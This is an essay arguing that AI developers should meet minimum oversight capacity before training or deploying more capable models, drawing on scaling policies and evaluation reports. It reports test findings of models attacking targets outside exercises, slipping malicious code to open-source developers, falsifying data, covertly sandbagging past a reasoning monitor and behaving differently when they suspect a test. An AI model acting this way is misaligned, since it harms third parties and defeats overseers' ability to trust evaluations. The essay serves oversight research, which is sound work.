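# Minimum oversight capacity as a condition for building more capable AI

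## Scaling policies and the people who carry them out

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The framework is also called a "scaling policy" because it governs scaling, which means making each generation of models more capable through more computing power or better methods. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

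These policies mostly cover the models and the protections around them. They give less space to the people who run the tests, try to break the protections, read the logs and make the decisions, although nothing in the policies works without these people.

### Where the form came from

Responsible scaling policies date from September 2023. METR, called ARC Evals until that December, had been developing the idea with the researcher Paul Christiano and advising companies on it. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy on 19 September. METR published a general account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week later. METR defines such a policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer is prepared to handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. A good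 policy covers five things: the limits (which observations would show that scaling has become unsafe), the protections the developer needs, the evaluations that catch warning signs, the response if a model passes the limits, and accountability for all of this.

METR hoped the idea would appeal to people with very different views of the risk. Someone who expects catastrophe soon should expect the policy to halt development soon, while someone who thinks the danger is remote should expect it to require little more than some testing. METR acknowledged that both expectations depend on accurate tests, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms.

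Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked developers to publish their safety policies. Its companion document, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), described "responsible capability scaling". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

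### From test to decision

These policies are conditional. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, gives their basic form: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs time to put them in place. X is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Y is a set of safeguards, measures that lower the risk from the model.

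In the primer's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice. It also requires the developer to store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

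Anthropic turned the formula into a procedure by committing to test for the next level of dangerous ability after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to train a model without any improvements in method. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and new tools. Since a training run can overshoot a threshold between tests, Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the trigger and the level of real concern. A model just short of the trigger at one test would have four times the effective compute by the next. Its effective compute could then grow by another factor of 1.5 during the evaluation before reaching the level of concern.

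After a trigger, the company would activate the stronger safeguards and carry on if they were ready. Otherwise, it would pause training and analyse the result. If staff concluded that the test was too cautious, they would write a better one. If they concluded that the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed. If they found that the model had already passed that level, they would immediately lock down the weights and call in the chief executive and the head of information security to consider deleting the weights.

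According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), the company dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support so precise a figure. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months. The shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, so the testers' time had become a constraint on the policy.

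The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the company's main reason was that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind, and less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, for instance when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Otherwise it now relies on published Risk Reports, in which it weighs the remaining risk against the benefits. This largely replaces a fixed rule with particular people's judgement of a written argument, so it matters more who those people are and what they can find out.

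### Capability steps in the life of one model

A capability step is a decision to build a more capable model or put it into use. Each model involves several of these decisions, and the public usually sees only the last.

Suppose a company plans a model well beyond its present best. Starting the training run is the first capability step. The model does not exist yet, so the company has only forecasts and tests on smaller predecessors. The UK government recommends such tests as a way to see how dangerous abilities grow with size. Some weeks into the run, evaluators test a half-trained version, and the decision to continue is another capability step. Training counts even though nobody is using the model, because a thief could take the weights. Anthropic also considered that a model might escape by its own actions during internal use. It called these containment risks, the risks of merely possessing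 a powerful model, and set conditions for training because of them.

After the training run ends, the company's own engineers start using the model to write code or run experiments. This is also a capability step, even though no customer has used the model yet. METR wrote in 2023 that a developer that could not prevent its model from helping with bioweapons would have to refrain from deploying it, "including internally". Public release follows, usually through an interface that lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Later the company may connect the model to the internet or to other software, or publish the weights, which it can never take back. The UK government lists these as separate stages that may need separate mitigations, and advises developers to deploy in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones.

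### Conditions on the model, the safeguards and the overseers

A framework can make a capability step depend on what the model can do, among other things. For example, Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons is whether the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use them. If it cannot, the company can proceed without further protection against that risk.

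In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to a condition on the safeguards around its models. Before training a model at the next level of danger, it would make its security good enough that criminal or terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the weights.

A scaling policy can also require that overseers be able to tell what the model is doing and act on what they learn. For example, a hypothetical company might have a red team, the people or systems it assigns to attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses before others do. Its policy could prohibit starting the next training run until the red team has found nine out of ten flaws that colleagues secretly planted. If the team found fewer, the company would have to wait, even with a harmless model and excellent safeguards.

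Oversight capacity is the staff, skill, tools, time and authority a developer has to find out what its models do and act on it. A capacity condition is a rule that the developer may not take a capability step until it has shown a stated level of oversight capacity. That level can be set with an input measure, which records what overseers have (headcount, hours, computing power), or a performance measure, which records what they can do. Testing whether overseers can find planted flaws is a performance measure. Requiring "at least twelve full-time evaluators" would be an input measure, which is much easier to check.

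The line between safeguards and oversight capacity is not perfectly sharp. In 2023 Anthropic required that "world-class experts" attack its safeguards for at least many dozens of hours on each topic and fail to extract seriously dangerous help. This is a condition on the safeguards, but it also specifies who must attack them and roughly for how long. Monitoring can fall on either side of the line. A filter that blocks a customer's request for a nerve agent recipe is a safeguard, while a system that lets staff discover what a model has been doing inside the company is part of oversight capacity, even if both run on similar software.

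### What oversight capacity consists of

Oversight capacity has four components, which can fail separately: evaluators, a red team, monitoring and interpretability tools, and decision procedures.

Evaluators design the tests, run them and interpret the results. The hardest part is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability so that a low score reflects the model's limits rather than the tester's. A model may fail a task and then succeed with a different prompt, some fine-tuning or an extra tool, and it may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that good elicitation probably takes highly experienced researchers with time and resources. A score can also overstate a model's ability if the model memorised similar problems in training. Evaluators must also choose how closely a test should resemble the real danger. They can put novices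 in a laboratory with a harmless substitute for a pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or give the model a written biology quiz, which is quick. A poor quiz result is some reassurance, but a good one doesn't show whether the model would be dangerous in practice.

A red team testing safeguards tries to find out what an attacker could get from the model with the protections switched on, whereas evaluators mostly want to know what the model can do at its best. This work requires knowledge of the relevant weapon or computer system as well as skill at manipulating language models, so Anthropic planned to pair subject experts with prompt engineers.

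Monitoring tools record and examine what a model does in use, and interpretability tools examine the computations inside it. Overseers need them because tests cover only a small sample of situations, while a model that a whole company relies on acts all day. The tools' usefulness depends partly on the model's monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect what it is doing and why from its reasoning, actions or internal activity. Even a well-staffed team will struggle to oversee a model if it cannot detect these things.

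Decision procedures determine who sees the evidence, who must agree, and who can stop a capability step. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, usually hear of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Such decision-makers may receive the evidence as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

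Thresholds can already push a company to build some oversight capacity. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as reporting that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next set of safeguards in time. This is evidence that safeguard requirements can lead to hiring, but they set no minimum staffing level, so a company would not break any rule just by missing its hiring plans.

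Outside evaluators, such as METR and the British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), supply some of what a company lacks. They bring expertise that the developer may not employ, more "eyes on the problem", as a UK government document puts it, and a check on the developer's own claims. The same document lists what they need: independence, enough time (and more of it as models become riskier or harder to evaluate), the ability to fine-tune the model, and access to versions without safety mitigations. Anthropic wants outside reviewers for its Risk Reports but notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. So outside capacity is limited too, and in a voluntary arrangement the developer still makes the decision.

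Should developers have to meet a capacity condition before they take a capability step, in addition to conditions on models and safeguards? Does such a rule already exist, in AI or elsewhere? None of the nine elements that METR found across company policies is a minimum level of staff or skill, although all twelve policies address accountability and seven address elicitation. The Seoul signatories promised to assign "sufficient resources" to their frameworks but gave no figure or test. Williams and Freund come closer by suggesting that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals, at relatively low cost. That would still be a promise about resources, and it would become a capacity condition only if the company also agreed not to proceed when it fell short.

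## Why a capability decision depends on the state of the overseers

A company that promised not to proceed when its oversight fell short would sometimes have to hold back a model that had passed every test. When a team finds nothing dangerous, that is a strong reason to think the model is safe only if the team is excellent, because a poor team could have missed a danger.

The argument has three steps:

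1. A "safe" test result is evidence of safety only in so far as the testers would have found the danger if it had been there.
2. How likely they were to find it depends on their skill, their time and their tools.
3. So a rule based on the result alone is incomplete, because it lets a developer go ahead on a weak pass as readily as on a strong one.

This argument applies to frontier safety frameworks because their safeguards depend on test results. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the frameworks' core idea as "evaluation-gated scaling". If testers miss a dangerous ability, the safeguards tied to it never come into force.

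The third step shows only that something is missing. That could be a capacity condition, but wider safety margins or stricter rules for the tests might also be enough.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and that testers pass every safe model. Out of a thousand such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. A team that catches 90% of the dangerous models lets 20 through, so 820 models pass and 2.4% of those are dangerous. A team that catches only 50% lets 100 through, so 900 pass and 11.1% of those are dangerous. A model that passes is therefore more than four times as likely to be dangerous if the weaker team tested it.

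In general, let p be the chance of danger before testing and d the detection rate, the chance that the testers catch a dangerous model. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(dangerous | pass) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p))

If d is zero, the result is p, and the company has learned nothing from testing. The table gives the chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed.

| Chance of danger before testing | Testers catch 50% | Testers catch 90% | Testers catch 99% |
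|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

More capable models are presumably more likely to be dangerous. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing, and the team catches half of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. To keep the risk at that level, the team would have to catch about 90% of dangerous models if the starting chance rose to 20%, and about 97% if it rose to 50%. The risk therefore grows if the team doesn't improve, which is a reason to check oversight again at each capability step instead of setting a standard once.

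If the testers also wrongly fail a fifth of the safe models, the risk with the better team rises only from 2.4% to 3.0%. Uncertainty about how good the testers are matters more. A company that thinks its testers are equally likely to catch 90% or 50% should use the average miss rate of 30%, which leaves a risk of 7.0%. A developer with a good team can therefore benefit from proving that the team is good.

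A failed safety test requires much less trust in the testers than a passed one. If they get a model to write a working cyberattack, the model can write one, however clumsy their methods. Yet company procedures have tended to apply more scrutiny to failures than to passes. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to investigate an alarming result and overrule it, but offered no way to detect a false pass. Collman and colleagues also reworded the companies' sentences to make their reliance on company judgment explicit, so that models that "pose" severe risks became models that the company "assesses to" pose them. They want each developer to estimate how often its tests err in each direction.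 They also think that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but their point about false passes holds even if the danger is modest.

### What the detection rate depends on

According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), testers work out how a model might cause harm, design proxy tasks that are smaller, safer stand-ins for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, the company infers that the model is safe to deploy. The paper identifies three assumptions behind this inference: the testers have thought of every relevant threat, a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the harmful activity itself, and the testers have got the model to show its full ability. A weak team could be wrong about any of these. It might overlook a route to a weapon that a specialist would know, or give up on a task that the model could do with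 better tools.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) illustrates the problem of elicitation with CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of flaw, which understated its ability. According to the paper, there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model.

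Better staff would help more with some dangers than with others. With misuse, the testers only need to find what malicious users could find, and the company can give them more access than those users will have. Barnett and Thiergart suggest letting testers fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored interface. If a model might cause harm on its own initiative, the testers have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and the model may deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify assuming that testers have elicited its full abilities in that case. More and better evaluators should therefore raise the detection rate for misuse, but there may be no team in the world good enough to test for autonomous harm, in which case a capacity condition, if applied honestly, would hold the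 model back.

One response is to allow for the testers' mistakes instead of examining the testers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do and keeping conservative safety margins. This is sensible, and probably easier than examining the team. But the margin has to cover whatever the testers might have missed, so choosing its size requires some idea of how good they are. Anthropic's sixfold buffer, since dropped, had a similar problem. Margins are therefore a partial substitute for oversight capacity, and a developer with weak testers could reasonably compensate by stopping much earlier.

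### Asking developers for evidence about themselves

If a pass is only as reliable as the team behind it, a developer that relies on one should have to show that its team is good. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose putting this kind of burden of proof on developers. A regulator would set an acceptable level for each type of risk, and a developer would have to show that its activities stayed below it. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. Their illustrative limit for a global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. To meet such a limit by testing alone, given the 20% starting chance above, testers would have to catch 99.996% of dangerous models if every dangerous model led to catastrophe. No developer could credibly claim that, so the case would need other kinds of evidence.

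Wasil and colleagues divide the evidence into technical and operational. The technical evidence concerns a model's behaviour, its internal workings and how the developer trained it, but some of it is evidence about the overseers. For instance, a regulator could ask whether developers can predict what their system will do in new situations. Another test would give developers 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and inputs on which all the models behave identically. The developers would have to identify the deceptive ones with interpretability tools, and how well they did would measure oversight capacity. However, Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that interpretability research had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

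The operational evidence concerns the organisation, and the paper discusses three examples: information security, safety culture and emergency response. For safety culture, Wasil and colleagues draw on the reviews that the International Atomic Energy Agency conducts at nuclear plants. Visiting experts watch procedures, interview and survey staff, and review past decisions. Among other things, they look at safety training and the share of its resources that the organisation devotes to safety. For emergency response, a developer would have to show that it can detect a sudden risk and manage it, for example by withdrawing a model or warning the government.

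The proposal comes close to a capacity condition, because permission to develop or deploy would depend partly on the organisation. But its operational section is short and sets no minimum number of evaluators or minimum detection rate. As written, the proposal could still allow a regulator to approve a persuasive technical case from a company with hardly anyone to check it.

### Why the capacity has to come first

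A company that discovers just before a training run that it has too few evaluators can't fix this in a week, because it has to find people, train them and build their tools. Collman and colleagues observe that in a new field such engineers are hard to hire or train, and that knowledge often passes slowly from one person to another. They don't say how long this takes, but several months seems a fair assumption for a team of any size, and the company needs to start that long before the capability step.

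The time available depends on the pace of progress, which has risen at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study, and Bot Mutiny's news article *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes its main figures. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

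The main published evidence is an index of benchmark scores that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Most of METR's best evidence came from other sources, and Anthropic redacted the majority of it, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have measured an input to oversight capacity. Without that check, the assessment provides evidence of how fast oversight needs to grow at Anthropic, but does not show whether it has.

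Suppose a developer needs nine months to build the team for its next capability step, and the step is twelve months away at the old pace. At 1.3 times that pace, the step is just over nine months away, and the team is barely ready in time. At twice the pace, it is six months away, and the team arrives three months late. At three times the pace, it is four months away. The developer therefore has to start hiring while the time left at the current pace is still longer than the time it takes to build the team.

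Hiring plans for oversight depend on forecasts of AI progress, and recent forecasts were too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A company that timed its hiring by such forecasts could be short of staff. A capacity condition would then delay the capability step until the company had enough overseers, whereas a hiring plan alone could let the step go ahead without them. Developers also cannot count on a natural slowdown, since Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

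Faster research could also leave the overseers effectively outnumbered, even if the company's headcount stays the same. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without access to the redacted evidence. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase fourfold to ninefold. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that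 AI must be speeding up researchers about tenfold.

Overseers who gained nothing from AI would thus be overseeing colleagues who did ten days' work in one. Overseers presumably gain something too, but whether they gain as much as their colleagues do depends on how far AI systems can be trusted with oversight work.

Under Anthropic's own policy, a doubling of the pace, plausibly due to AI, is a threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

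### Whether other rules already cover this

Someone could accept all of this and still think a capacity condition is redundant, because a framework that requires good evaluations already requires people who can carry them out.

This objection is right about some evaluation rules. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer might argue that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The developer would have to document its elicitation and submit the report, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent review. Evidence that the testers had fine-tuned the model or followed outside guidelines would strengthen the case. An unskilled team would have trouble producing such a record. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and halt development if a company could not justify the assumptions behind its tests to outside experts. Such a rule is in effect a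 capacity condition for evaluators. The objection therefore holds when competent outsiders check the method as well as the result, and when they can tell whether the method was adequate for the danger in question, as they can for misuse.

When a company mostly judges its own evaluation methods, a bad evaluation can go unnoticed, because one that finds nothing looks much like a good one. Even an elaborate written case can leave open whether the evaluations were good enough. Google DeepMind has argued in a safety case that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that such tests were enough for such a serious claim.

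Outsiders may also need unusual access to spot a problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, and it published its review sixteen weeks after 15 July.

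Better evaluation rules also cannot guide the decision to start training, because there is no model to evaluate yet. Having evaluated the last model well is some evidence of the team's ability, but people leave, and evaluating the next model may require skills the team never had.

The same objection can be made about safeguards, since a company that is required to have strong protections must employ people to run them. The objection is most convincing when the rule itself requires those people. Anthropic could not have met its 2023 condition on expert attacks without finding the experts, and its safeguard deadlines did lead it to hire.

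But the stronger safeguards usually apply only if evaluators find that a model is dangerous. In the example with a 20% chance of danger, the better team would miss a dangerous model in 2% of all cases and the weaker team in 10%, and those models would go ahead without the extra protection however strict the safeguard rule was. A developer could avoid this by giving every new model its strongest safeguards without waiting for a test result, which would make the objection much stronger.

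A company can install a safeguard without staffing it. For example, a logging system may technically satisfy a rule even if nobody reads its alerts. Companies also design safeguards for dangers they have already thought of. When a model does something nobody planned for, the outcome depends on whether someone notices, understands what is happening, and can quickly reach a person with the authority to shut the model down.

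## Evaluator staffing, time and skill

A model's evaluators are the people most likely to notice something wrong with it before release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case because the company described the testing at length in a system card, a report on tests and their results that a developer publishes with a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes findings from outside groups and the limits those groups placed on them.

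### The work on a single model

Evaluators have to choose which dangers to look for and build a scenario for each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulated environment. In some runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it used fake identities and honest contributions to win the trust of open-source developers, then tried to get them to accept malicious code. A tester who checked only whether Astra solved the challenge would have missed this. AISI warned that its tests covered a narrow range of bad behaviour. A team with fewer people, or without specialists in some field, will leave more dangers untested.

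To elicit a model's full ability, evaluators often switch off its protections, which makes the test itself hazardous. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that Anthropic ran without its usual safety monitoring. The team therefore needs people who can build a secure test environment as well as people who can elicit a model's full ability. Without a secure environment, it may have to choose between a weak test and a dangerous one.

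Each test also needs enough runs. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. If a behaviour occurs in a share r of runs, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. At Astra's rate, testers would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data in 100 runs, and an 18% chance in 1,000. A team that is short of time or computing power can easily miss a rare failure, which may matter a great deal in a model that millions of people use.

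Scoring takes more human attention than is apparent from the final scores. In one set of tests, OpenAI used a second model to monitor Astra for misbehaviour and compared the monitor's verdicts with a grader's. On a test of whether Astra asked for consent before acting, staff read the runs and found that most of the apparent misses came from flaws in the test, such as disagreement over which file operation needed permission. In another test, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked the same confidential figures. The monitor caught Astra more often, which would look like an improvement from the scores alone, but this was only because Astra hid the figures in more obvious places.

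Finally, someone has to write down what the results mean. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its discussion of Astra's alignment to explain which tests it had built after training and stress that seeing no failures does not establish reliability. On 22 September it corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. The wrong health scores probably did little damage, but a similar mistake in a weapons test would have been discovered nineteen days after the release.

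The written judgement also applies only to the version and set-up that the team tested. According to Gioino, Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that published evaluations may not have reflected how the companies had been using their models. Chan based this on the summer's incidents and did not have figures.

### How much the testers' choices change the result

Evaluators can measure the effect of elicitation directly by keeping the model fixed and changing the test. OpenAI did this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge. It gave 400 of the questions to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and sampled three answers to each. When it told the models to underperform, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, although their underlying knowledge was the same.

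Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught under 11% of the questions that Astra had sandbagged, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. The experiment is not evidence that either model sandbags by choice, because both were following instructions, but it means evaluators cannot assume they would notice if one did.

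AISI found that a small change in wording could have an even larger effect. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when AISI's instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. These figures measure the model's inclination to attack rather than its ability. Even so, a team with time to test only one version could have reported either figure, leaving readers with a very different impression of the model.

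These comparisons are good evidence that results depend on the testers' methods, as GPT-4 Turbo's misleading 5% score on exploiting software flaws suggested. They are much weaker evidence about staffing, because none of them varied the size or experience of the team. A company could measure how much a fifth evaluator or a third week helps by giving the same model to several teams with different resources and comparing what they find. Such evidence is necessary for a capacity condition that sets a headcount, but less important for one that sets a detection rate and lets the company work out how many people it needs.

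### Time before release

*Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page, cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers "just a few days" for evaluations that had once taken weeks or months. The page lists more than six months of evaluation for GPT-4 in 2023 and less than a week for o3 in 2025. That would be a cut of over 95%, but the two figures may not cover the same activities, since one comes from OpenAI's system card and the other from the newspaper's sources. According to the page, OpenAI also published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, another 2025 model.

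Apollo had three days to evaluate Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. OpenAI's own staff had longer. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the release, describes how the company gathered more evidence and ran more tests after an early assessment that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

A short window can still allow a strong test, because automation lets testers do far more in a day than they once could. Apollo managed at least 30,000 runs of a single scenario in its three days. But three days leave little time for a second round, in which testers read the odd results, work out what might explain them and build a new test to check. AISI, for instance, saw that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but could not tell how far this explained the attacks. It was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI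 published its findings.

Apollo had a similar problem. At the highest reasoning-effort setting, Astra mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Given this and the short window, Apollo did not think the low rates of misbehaviour were substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but had the same doubt about whether the model was behaving differently because it recognised the test. Running the same tests more times would not have resolved the doubt in either case. The testers needed time and skill to build situations that a model would take for real.

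### Tests that are too easy

A company can use a test to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the model does badly on it. Once models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated and can no longer rule out the danger. It also gives little indication of how far the ability extends.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is an example from outside the company. The analysis measures what Astra can do without a chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model normally produces before it answers. This matters for oversight because people and monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble. A time horizon is roughly the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Analysts estimate it by fitting a logistic curve to the model's results, usually of the form

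P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. To find h, they need some tasks that the model often fails. But Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the suite, whereas GPT-5.5 had saturated only four. So the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. They checked how sensitive the answer was to this assumption, but it still rests partly on tasks that nobody has written. Writing them would be slow, because an expert would probably have to spend days on a 96-hour task just to confirm its length.

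Tests of a model's good behaviour also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, in which outside content such as a web page carries instructions meant to hijack a model, because recent models pass them almost every time. It also built a new set of difficult conversations from real use after its standard safety tests had become too easy. These changes mean that scores from different system cards are generally no longer comparable. Evaluators have to run older models on the new tests to see whether anything has improved.

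If a company cannot build a harder test in time, it can assume the model is dangerous and protect it accordingly. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it tightened its internal controls because it judged that the model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. It concluded only later that the model had reached that level. This approach can make up for a shortage of evaluators as long as the company has stronger safeguards left to apply.

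### Counting the staff

Outsiders can see resignations, pledges and reorganisations more easily than the number of people testing a model. In August, Fortune (2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that resignations had decimated the company's staff for "AGI safety", work on preventing a future AI with general human-level ability from causing a catastrophe. The article named eight people who had left after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned that May. The number of AGI safety staff is a poor guide to the number of evaluators, because it includes researchers who may never evaluate a product and probably leaves out many people who test current models for misuse.

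Computing power is another input to oversight. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing resources to the superalignment team. When Leike resigned, he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved it almost immediately after its two leaders left. Although the promise specified an amount, OpenAI did not make any capability step conditional on keeping it.

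WIRED reports that Johannes Heidecke became OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found another company, and that Mia Glaese has since taken over. OpenAI told WIRED that it wanted safety work to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That could give the evaluators more influence, or it could weaken them by making them answer to the people whose models they test.

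Lists of departures can also overstate the loss. In February, Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent resignations in a week at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, but another was Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. The lists also leave out new hires.

These facts don't show how many people evaluate any current model. For a capacity condition, the useful figures would be how many full-time staff design, run or interpret tests for severe risks on a given date, and how many of these positions are vacant. Companies could publish both numbers without exposing their test methods.

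### Losing people between models

A team that was adequate for one model may have shrunk by the next. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the beginning of October 2026, after three and a half years there in which he led the safety reports for 12 launches. He explained the decision in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. If so, few people there can remember how the company tested its earlier models.

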